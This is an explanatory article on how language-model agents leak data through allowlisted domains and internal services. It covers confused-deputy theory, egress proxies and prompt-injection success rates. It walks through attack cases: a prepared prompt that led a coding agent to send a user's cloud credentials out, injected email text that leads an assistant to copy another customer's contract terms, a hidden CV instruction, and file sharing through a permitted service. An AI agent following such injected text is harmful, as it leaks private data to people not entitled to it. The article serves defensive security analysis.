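# Confused-deputy and data-exfiltration risks when language model agents use allowlisted domains and internal services

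## What a tool-using agent can reach, and what a domain allowlist checks

A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are software functions that search a mailbox, open a file, run a program or send a request over the web. Companies give agents access to private data because the work requires it. Many then use a domain allowlist, which lets the agent contact only the internet domains on the list. They hope private data cannot get out if the agent can contact only domains they trust. How well this works depends on what the agent can reach and which part of an outgoing request the allowlist checks.

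### The agent loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output, for instance by calling a function the model has selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The agent's software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, a description of the working environment, and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives values for its parameters. The software carries out each call, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again until it produces a final answer. A single request can lead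 to hundreds of calls.

The surrounding software, not the model, accesses the mailbox, using credentials (a password, a key or an access token) that somebody stored beforehand. Tool output enters the same context as the instructions, so an employee's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in one long sequence. As a result, the model can follow instructions in the email instead of the employee's request.

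### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that links an agent to one service, such as a mail system or a database. Most developers now build connectors to a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to avoid writing a new integration for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. It has spread quickly. In July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

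The *Architecture* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the user works in. It runs the model, keeps the full conversation, and is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The host contains one client for each connection to a server. A server offers tools and data, and may be a process on the same machine or a remote service run by someone else. It receives only what the host sends it and cannot inspect the other servers.

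Little information travels over such a connection. In the sample call that the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol publish, the request contains the tool's name, the argument values, the protocol version and the identity of the client software. No field records whether the call was prompted by something the user typed or by a sentence in a document the agent had just opened.

The stored credential then determines what the call can do. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes this for the connector to GitHub, a site that hosts public and private code. The user supplies a key once, and the connector can then reach every repository the key opens, with all of the key's privileges. A task that involves only one public repository still runs with this full access.

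### An example: the contract assistant

In a hypothetical company, an assistant helps staff answer customers. It reads incoming customer mail, consults a folder of contracts, and records work in an internal ticket system. It may contact only two hosts outside the company. One is a document service, where the company converts and stores files. The other is a software package registry, a public library from which programs download ready-made components.

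| Service | What the assistant can read | What it can write | Whose credentials it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer mailbox | All incoming customer mail | Nothing | The assistant's own service account |
| Contract folder | Every contract | Nothing | The assistant's own service account |
| Ticket system | Tickets the employee can see | New tickets and comments | The employee who gave the task |
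| Document service | Files in the company's account | Files in the company's account | A key issued to the company |
| Package registry | Public packages | Nothing, as the company intends it | None |

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. The last column of the table shows the assistant's principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts and whose permissions it uses. Its authority is everything those permissions let it do. All five services are permitted services, meaning that the assistant's rules let it contact them. The three internal ones connect through MCP servers. The domain allowlist contains only the two outside hosts.

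Agents that write and run code routinely need a package registry, though it may look like an odd thing to give an office assistant. One Anthropic product has a built-in allowlist that groups domains by purpose, and users can turn off every group except package management. OpenAI's preset list for Codex has about seventy domains, so a list with two entries is strict by comparison. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows that the preset covers the main package registries along with GitHub, Google and Microsoft.

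### One request through the proxy

Suppose a customer emails a price list in an unusual file format, and an employee asks the assistant to compare it with the contract. The model writes a short program to read the file. The program needs a component the machine lacks, so the next tool call is a command to download it from the registry.

The command runs in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. Anthropic's sandbox has one part that limits which files a program can change and another that limits which network addresses it can reach. The documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, explains the network part in enough detail to trace the download.

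A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. Its outgoing traffic must pass through an egress proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, where the command cannot alter it. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the real one. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. Settings in the command's environment direct traffic to the proxy, and a program that ignores them fails to connect, even to a permitted host.

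The command gives the proxy a host name, which the proxy compares with the lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the user may get a prompt to allow it; under a stricter setting, the proxy refuses the connection. The registry is on the allowed list, so the proxy next looks up the IP address behind the name and refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine. Otherwise, it opens the connection and passes the data along.

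A web request contains more than a host name, though. Its method distinguishes fetching from submitting, and its path identifies one page or function on the host. It often carries a credential that identifies the account to use, and it may have a body containing the data itself. An encrypted connection encrypts all of this, and Anthropic's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. The proxy bases its decision on the host name, which the program in the sandbox supplied. If the assistant's program had sent the price list to the registry instead of fetching a component from it, the proxy would have made the same decision.

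Other vendors use much the same design. Docker also runs a proxy outside its agent sandboxes and notes that the filter restricts domains without inspecting the content of the traffic. OpenAI lets customers limit an agent to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request information, and block the methods meant for submitting or changing it. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic at the proxy to protect credentials. The sandboxed program receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved hosts. Anthropic says this setting adds no content filtering, and customers who want filtering have to supply a different proxy.

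The sandbox also covers only part of the agent. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The file tools, the built-in web tools and the MCP servers run outside it, and its list of allowed domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin writes that its sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. If the company in the example uses a design like these, the assistant's download passes through the proxy but its ticket entries do not.

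### Exfiltration, prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses a NIST standard's definition, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". For agents, it is more useful to define exfiltration by who receives the data, as the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Under this definition, copying a contract clause into a ticket that the wrong department reads would be exfiltration, even if the clause never left the company's systems. Storing a contract with the document service would not count if it stayed in the company's own account.

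Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no right to instruct the model. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and direct when it comes through the user's input. NIST uses "direct" for cases where the user is attacking the system, while Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses it for cases where someone else has deceived the user.

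The case behind that second usage shows why companies want a barrier that does not depend on the model's judgement. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic got a colleague to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the agent to collect the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment work reliably in this situation: file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach, and egress controls that block the transfer regardless of anyone's intent.

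*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could control), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties blocks this route.

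The contract assistant is designed to hold the company's contracts and to receive mail from anyone who knows the company's address. Removing either capability would make it useless or much less useful, which leaves restricting its ability to send data out. Willison lists seventeen reported cases from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave.

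The alternatives are weaker than they sound. A company can have a person approve each risky step, but Anthropic's usage records showed that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Adding the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. A company can also buy a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, but Willison is deeply suspicious of these. Vendors tend to advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which is not good enough for web security.

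An allowlist is attractive because it consistently allows or blocks a given domain, regardless of the wording of an email. When OpenAI added internet access to Codex, it left the feature off by default and offered an allowlist to customers who turned it on. Willison called this approach sensible.

Willison's wording of the third property covers any outward communication that could be used to steal data, including loading an image or showing the user a link to click. An allowlist therefore removes that property only if no listed domain can pass data on to somebody else, which the proxy cannot establish. Anthropic and Docker both leave it to the customer to allow only domains it trusts, and both warn that a broad domain such as GitHub's can itself be used to exfiltrate data, because permission to reach a host extends to everything a visitor can do there. The company in the example is therefore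 trusting every function of its document service and of the registry, including those it has never used.

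## The confused deputy: one program acting with authority from two sources

Data that the contract assistant sends to a listed host can reach the wrong people even when the egress proxy works as designed. This kind of failure is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it, because that person's input led it to do so. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*.

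### Hardy's compiler

The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, who worked with the system, calls the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

The program was a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it the "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in the directory where it was stored.

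The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that sent debugging output to whatever file the customer named was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare added the license. To notice this, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not clear what to change.

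Hardy rejects the obvious repairs, which all add a check to the compiler. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need an update whenever a new one appeared.

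Narrowing the license to cover only the statistics file would still let a customer name (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroy the statistics. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that this file needs protection too. In some retellings, such as UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler itself updates the billing file. Narrowing the license can't protect the billing file in that version, because the compiler has to write to it.

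Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer lent it his authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it the license. The compiler needed the customer's authority to write debugging output and the license to write statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using.

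Tymshare then added a system call (a request to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it selected the customer's, an attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, the system had other kinds of permission besides file access, and Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call. When he last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they already needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either opened a hole in a program that had been secure or broke one that had worked. He preferred to start again with capabilities, unforgeable references that name a resource and authorise its use.

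### When a program is a confused deputy

Three conditions must all hold:

1. The program has authority that the requester lacks.
2. The requester influences what the program acts on.
3. The check that permits the action considers only the program, not the requester.

Hardy's case required all three conditions. If the customer had been allowed to overwrite the billing file, they would not have needed the compiler to do it. If the compiler had always written its debugging output to the same file, the customer could not have named the billing file instead. If the operating system had checked the customer's own permissions, it would have refused to open the billing file for the debugging output.

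*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines the confused deputy formally. Let Priv(U) be the set of pairs (o, r) such that a user U may perform operation o on resource r, and let Priv(D) be the same for a deputy D. A confused deputy occurs when a request from U causes D to perform o on r, where (o, r) is in Priv(D) but not in Priv(U).

This leaves out the check and, read literally, covers too much. On every ordinary run, a customer with no right to write to (SYSX)STAT caused the compiler to write to it, as Tymshare wanted. Gallo can exclude these runs because Priv(U) may also include operations that U is entitled to cause through another program. But somebody then has to decide what each user is entitled to cause, and Tymshare's file permissions did not record that.

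It is normal for someone to be able to cause an effect without having direct permission for it. In a mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) started under the title *Permity*, Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, gives the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file containing a home page, yet any visitor can see its contents by requesting the page. The server's purpose is to give visitors this authority without giving them permission to read the file. In the same discussion, Mark Miller, a capabilities researcher, describes the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which someone's actual authority exceeds what was intended.

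Definitions differ most on the second condition. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, defines a confused deputy as one that uses its own permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. Hardy's example fits this definition because the customer chose the file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, also count cases in which the attacker controls only the data. Their example is a web server that writes an outsider's input into a protected database. The database is already set, and the outsider influences only what goes into it.

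Rajani and colleagues turn this into a test. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker would like to change, either the attacker cannot affect its final contents or the attacker could have written those contents directly. They exempt parts of a program that are meant to act on someone else's input. For instance, a bill may depend on the size of the customer's source file, as long as the compiler calculates the amount.

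The wider definition suits agents better. A stranger's email might change what the assistant writes in a tool call without changing the call's destination. A definition that requires the stranger to name the destination would exclude this case.

The third condition usually holds because of ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes without the program specifying which permission each request relies on. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay from a web-server project, compares it to processor time and memory, which programs use without explicitly mentioning them. Browser cookies work this way. After a user logs in to a site, the browser attaches the login cookie to every request to that site, including requests triggered by a page on another site. Web developers commonly deal with this by making the authority explicit. They put an unguessable secret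 into the site's own forms, and the site accepts a request only if it contains the secret, which a page elsewhere cannot supply.

### Neighbouring problems

People often use "confused deputy" for any incident in which a trusted program does something harmful. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread Miller (2026) opened, Karp complains that many people he works with look for a bug in the deputy. Hardy's compiler had no such bug. The tests below distinguish the confused deputy from three problems that people mistake for it, and identify two web attacks that are special cases of it.

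| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An attacker obtains a password or key and uses it | Could the attacker carry on if somebody switched the program off? |
| Trojan horse | A user runs a program that its author wrote to misuse the user's authority | Did the program's author plan the harm? |
| Ordinary privilege escalation | An attacker exploits a flaw to gain permissions | Did a component break its own rules? |
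| Cross-site request forgery | A web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site | Did the browser attach the visitor's login to a request that another site caused? |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider causes a server to contact an address of the outsider's choice | Did the server reach something that the outsider could not reach directly? |

In the first three rows, a "yes" suggests that the case is not a confused deputy. Hardy's customer never held the license, so he could do nothing without the compiler. For the same reason, some protections against theft don't prevent confused-deputy problems. Gallo discusses access tokens tied to a key that only the rightful holder has. A thief can't use such a token, but the rightful holder can still use it for the wrong requester.

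Real incidents can be harder to classify. In Duke (2025), *confused deputies in github?*, a short exchange about a reported GitHub problem, Matt Rice doubts that the confused-deputy label fits, because the attacker seemed to have received the secrets directly and could run arbitrary code. In the traditional problem, the attacker does not modify the deputy.

Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem", because both problems depend on a user giving a program his full authority by running it. A Trojan horse is a hostile program that victimizes its user, whereas the compiler was an honest program with a hostile user. Rajani and colleagues classify confused-deputy attacks as a kind of privilege escalation. The test in the table therefore concerns only ordinary privilege escalation, in which some component fails to do what its designers specified, unlike the operating system at Tymshare,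 which applied its rule correctly.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is the confused deputy most web developers know, with the browser in the compiler's role. In a discussion of web standards, the security researcher Tyler Close (2010) said he had been writing "CSRF" when he meant the general confused-deputy problem, because some people found it easier to understand.

In server-side request forgery, the server's authority is often just its position inside a company's network, where it can reach internal addresses that an outsider cannot. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares this attack to one in which an agent sends out private data after reading a hostile web page. In server-side request forgery, the outsider controls the request's parameters directly. An outsider attacking an agent instead writes text that influences which request the model makes, and doesn't need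 to know the format the tool expects.

### Can access lists solve it?

Hardy leaves his readers the exercise of showing that access lists do not solve the problem. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and records who may do what with it. Close addresses this question in *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories. He claims that access lists cannot produce correct access decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information required is lost when one program sends a message to another.

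With Hardy's statistics file as the example, the argument has five steps:

1. An access list decides from the identity of the requester, the resource and the operation.
2. The customer asks the compiler to act, but the request that reaches the file comes from the compiler.
3. The right answer depends on whose authority the compiler should be using. It should be able to write (SYSX)STAT to record statistics, but not because a customer named that file for debugging output.
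4. The request does not carry this information.
5. Both requests therefore look identical: the same program asks to write the same file. The list has to give them the same answer, and one of the answers will be wrong.

The last step is hard to dispute, since a rule cannot distinguish between identical inputs. Step 4 is the weak point. Many systems work the way it describes, but a designer could keep the access lists and pass along the missing information. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected *ACLs Don't*, though the rejection alone is little evidence of whether the argument is sound.

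Java and Microsoft's .NET already used one way of adding the information. When code requests a protected resource, the system examines the call stack, which is the chain of functions that have been called but have not yet finished. *Stack Inspection*, a paper on the theory of this method, describes the basic rule as granting the request only the rights that every caller in the chain has. In the compiler example, this rule would protect the billing file, because the customer has no right to write to it, but it would also block the statistics for the same reason. The programmer would have to mark the statistics code as an exception, which is much like switching hats.

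Stack inspection also misses code that has finished and left the stack but may have influenced what happens next, as Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) point out in *Beyond stack inspection*. This gap is much larger for an agent. An email that the assistant read ten steps earlier is data that was never on the stack, but it can still influence the assistant's actions through the model's context.

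Rajani and colleagues have a better objection, based on a small formal language in which they keep the access checks and label each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it. The system blocks a write to a protected location if an attacker could have influenced the value. The full version also tracks influence on which branch of the program runs. They prove that this version prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, including attacks on data that capabilities fail to stop.

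Close's argument works against access lists that check only the immediate requester, and Rajani and colleagues agree that these offer no defence. However, the proof covers only unauthorised writing, while exfiltration starts with reading something private. It also does not show that capabilities are the only alternative, because labels can retain the information these lists lack. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a paper on assistants that answer questions from stored documents, attributes the limited use of label-based systems to the work of managing the labels. A model's output may also depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system would have to treat nearly everything the assistant produces after opening a stranger's email as influenced by the stranger.

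Step 4 also applies to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, because their tool calls do not record whose words prompted them. The receiving service therefore cannot distinguish an employee's request from a customer's, no matter how carefully its owner wrote the access list.

### The agent as deputy

Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, and the contract assistant has it from three: its own service account, the employee's credentials and the company's key. Gallo proves that a system's rules permit a confused deputy if the system approves any action covered by at least one of the program's credentials, and the program can choose which credential to use without regard to who made the request.

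This can happen without any prompt injection. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise a customer's contract that company policy bars her from seeing. The assistant requests the file with the service account's credentials, which open every contract. The folder returns the file because it checks only the assistant's authority, even though the employee chose the file. This is the same problem as in Hardy's case, except that the file is read rather than overwritten.

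The requester can also be a customer with no account at the company. If text in an email leads the model to open another customer's contract and copy its terms into a ticket, the agent uses the assistant's valid account to access the folder and the employee's valid credentials to write the ticket. The deputy is the agent as a whole, since the model chooses the action and the software supplies the credentials.

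One might object that the customer asked for nothing, and that the assistant, which went and read the mail, was perhaps just careless with its sources. Security researchers debated almost the same point in Karp (2025), *Is this a confused deputy?*. In Karp's example, Alice asks Bob's service which of a set of files to update. Bob names a file that she should not touch, and she overwrites it using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser called Bob a malicious trustee, not someone exploiting a confused deputy. Raoul Duke argued that Alice cannot be a deputy because she asked for the instructions and could have checked them. Karp replied that people could say the same of the compiler, which could also have checked the file name. Mike Stay agreed that Alice corresponds to the compiler and Bob to its user.

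Karp and Stay are right by the three conditions, because Alice has authority that Bob lacks, Bob influences what she does with it, and the file system checks only Alice. It does not matter who started the conversation, so the concept can also apply to agents, which often request text and then act on it.

### The permitted service as deputy

A service on the allowlist can be a confused deputy even if the model behaves perfectly. Suppose the company's document service can share files with outside recipients. The proxy stops a program in the assistant's sandbox from contacting those recipients directly, but the program can ask the document service to share a file with them. The request influences both which file is sent and who receives it. The service checks only whether the company's key is valid.

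All three conditions hold. The sandboxed program is the requester, and the document service is the deputy, whose authority is its ability to reach the outside world. The program's connection to the service passes through the company's proxy, but the service's connection to the recipient does not, because it starts on somebody else's machines.

The vendor could reasonably reply that nothing went wrong. It offers a sharing function, the company has an account, and the request included the right key. The service is a confused deputy only under the company's rule that contracts must not leave the company, and nobody told the vendor about that rule. A bug report to the vendor may therefore achieve little.

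Services that act for many customers can also mix up their callers. In Karp (2025), *Relevant to the recent thread*, John Kemp describes this problem at Amazon Web Services, where one account can let another take on a role in it. The permission system can misidentify the account making the request. Amazon's remedy is an "external ID", a secret that the receiving account shares with the requesting account and that accompanies the request. The ID supplies the kind of information that is missing according to step 4 of Close's argument. Karp disagrees about the cause. He thinks the problem is that services can delegate a task only by impersonating one another.

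The right repair depends on which component is the deputy. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would protect the company from the customer's email, but another program with access to the company's key could still make the same call to the document service. Removing the sharing function would not stop the employee from reading the forbidden contract.

### Which principal, or what the principal intended?

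Lan and colleagues argue that agents are confused in a new way, because the ambiguity is about what the principal intended rather than, as in traditional cases, which principal the deputy serves. Universities teach Hardy's case as the traditional kind. Purdue University's lecture slides *Analyzing DAC* describe the compiler as the deputy of two masters, with no way to tell which one it is serving when it writes.

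Their explanation of the second half is less convincing. They say an agent cannot reliably distinguish a user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page. But that mostly depends on who wrote the instruction. If the agent knew who wrote every sentence, it could often tell them apart without knowing anything more about what the user wanted.

The employee who asks for a forbidden contract is a counterexample to the new reading because her intention is clear. The assistant uses its own authority when it should use hers, and something like Hardy's hat switch would fix this.

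Making the assistant select an authority first would not help with the customer's email. The assistant is working on the employee's task, so it would select her credentials, which are the right ones for writing a ticket, and the ticket system would accept the entry. The customer has no authority of his own; the assistant mistakes his words for hers. Lan and colleagues are right that the older description does not fit, but the assistant's problem is that it has no reliable record of which words came from the employee.

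Now suppose the employee tells the assistant to do whatever the customer's email asks. Knowing who wrote each sentence is no longer enough to decide which requests the assistant should follow, because she has told it to follow the customer's. She surely meant to let him have his new price list compared with his own contract, but surely not to let him see another customer's prices. Both requests come from the same person in the same email, and only the employee's intention distinguishes them. The reading in *Silent Egress* is correct in this case.

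The two readings describe different failures, and an agent can have both. Miller remarks in the 2026 *Confused deputy* thread that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". This is true of the compiler, which did what its programmers had written. They knew which lines produced statistics and which produced debugging output, so they could put a hat switch in the right place. An agent has no such lines, because the model decides what to do from a context that includes the customer's email. If the model also had to declare whose authority each call should use, the email could influence that declaration too.

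A check outside the model could block the employee's request for a contract she doesn't have permission to access. But if the employee had access to both contracts, the same check would allow the customer's second request. To block that request, someone would have to specify, before the assistant opened the email, that the task involves only one of the contracts.

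## Prompt injection: how outside text comes to direct an agent

A customer's email can direct the contract assistant if the model treats a sentence in it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Developers have since made this mistake much rarer in the best models, but may never be able to rule it out.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

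Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor can then type SQL into a field meant for a surname, and the database will run it, allowing the visitor to read or change all of its data.

David C's first premise is that SQL injection and several other classic flaws occur because a system executes data from an outsider as an instruction. Prompt injection looks like another flaw of this kind. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applicants' CVs, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

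The second premise is that programmers can fix the older flaws, because a database handles instructions and data differently. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with gaps and sends the visitor's input separately, as values for the gaps. The database never treats those values as commands, and websites now rarely have the problem.

According to the third premise, a language model does not separate instructions from data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark outside content as data, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for attacks. Marking and training reduce the risk. Filters that block known phrases are weaker because an attacker can reword a request. In David C's view, all these measures try to add the distinction between instructions and data to a technology that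 does not make it.

David C concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection and should think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair Hardy's compiler by making it choose which authority to use, but David C doubts that anyone can repair a model, so designers have to limit the damage a confused model can do.

David C writes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated, and a little later that the risk "can't be mitigated". Only the weaker claim follows from the premises. A model produces its output by predicting tokens, but this does not settle what it can learn. It can learn to ignore instructions in emails, perhaps extremely well. However, training can't provide the guarantee that comes with a parameterised query, which is safe for every input, including those nobody has thought of, because of how the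 database works. Training only supports a claim about how often attacks succeed, and only for attacks similar to those somebody has tried.

An employee may want the assistant to do some of what a customer's email asks, but even a perfect separation of instructions from data would block the reasonable requests along with the hostile ones.

### Has training made attacks rare?

Companies accept small failure rates in most of what they buy. If training has made successful injections rare enough, the lack of a guarantee against them may not matter much. AI developers have some good numbers to support the claim that training has made them rare.

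One method is to automate the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models, so that the company could fix them before wider release. By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative.

OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red. In the August 2026 results covered by TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Indirect attacks on two sister models, Terra and Luna, had average success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

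OpenAI published new figures for GPT-6 Sol in October. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. If the August and October tests are comparable, OpenAI cut that rate by about a quarter in two months. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the contract assistant because its attackers would send emails.

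Anthropic has reported lower attack success rates on some tests. In May 2026, it reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Attackers who could make 100 attempts, adapting to earlier results, succeeded in about 5–6% of cases. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

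Tests on coding tasks also show progress. In a review of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) found an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, when attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test covered.

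None of these figures is for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI says the earlier GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Robustness is fairly clearly improving, but a rate measured on an older model can't be used as the rate for a newer one.

An attack success rate measured on one task cannot be assumed to hold for another. VentureBeat compared two settings in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

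Measured success rates also depend on who designs the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a particular defence can defeat most defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests, so a low rate may reflect weak attacks. The security company PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It claims higher success rates against leading models from every provider than any other benchmark. PromptArmor has a reason to want high rates because it sells protection against such attacks, while model developers have a reason to want low ones.

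The objection is partly right. Training has made many attacks unlikely to succeed, which David C's argument gave no reason to expect or rule out. But published success rates for indirect attacks are well above zero, and they depend heavily on the task and the attacker's effort.

### How a small rate adds up

An attacker can usually try again. Anyone who knows the contract assistant's address can send it another email, at almost no cost.

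If an attacker's attempts each succeed independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 4.7, *p* is about 0.001, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is higher than the 5–6% Anthropic measured.

Rounding could explain that gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. But it can't explain the results for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, the cumulative rate would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt if attempts were independent. VentureBeat reports a rate of 78.6% at the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

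Repeated attempts at the same target are not independent, because some targets have a weakness that an attacker will find sooner or later, and others may have none. Suppose that 7% of test scenarios have a weakness, that attacks on those succeed 1.43% of the time, and that attacks on the rest always fail. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts, however, the attacker has succeeded in about 5.3% of all scenarios, not the 9.5% that independence would imply. For a company in the vulnerable 7%, the chance of a breach in those 100 attempts is about 76%.

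Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, since an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may be more likely to succeed the next time. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and that failed tool calls can reveal it early if someone is checking them.

If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 companies, and each company's agent has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions in it, the attack will succeed ten times on average. That average is the same even if the outcomes aren't independent. If all the agents use the same model, for example, the successes may come in a cluster or not at all.

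### Cheaper models

Many of these figures come from models near the top of their makers' ranges, but a company that handles thousands of customer emails a day may prefer a cheaper model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a paper mainly about how agent software checks tool calls, summarises a test of 27 models that suggests cheaper models are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

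The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagships, so the cheaper models took the unauthorised action about 3.2 times as often. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air took it every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

The attacks in this comparison were "task-aligned", meaning that the hostile text presented the dangerous action as something the user's task required. For some models, Mellafe Zuvic also gives results for a crude version that requested the same action without that pretext. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action in the crude trials but did so in 57.1% of the task-aligned ones. The rate for Mistral Large rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A developer who tested either model only with crude attacks would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability to task-aligned ones.

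The pretext doesn't always help the attacker. With Latam-GPT, a model based on Llama, it raised the attack's success rate in English from 32% to 52% but lowered it in Spanish from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that the model may be more robust in Spanish, but also that it may have had trouble producing tool calls in the required format. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because refusals and badly formatted tool calls both count as failed attacks.

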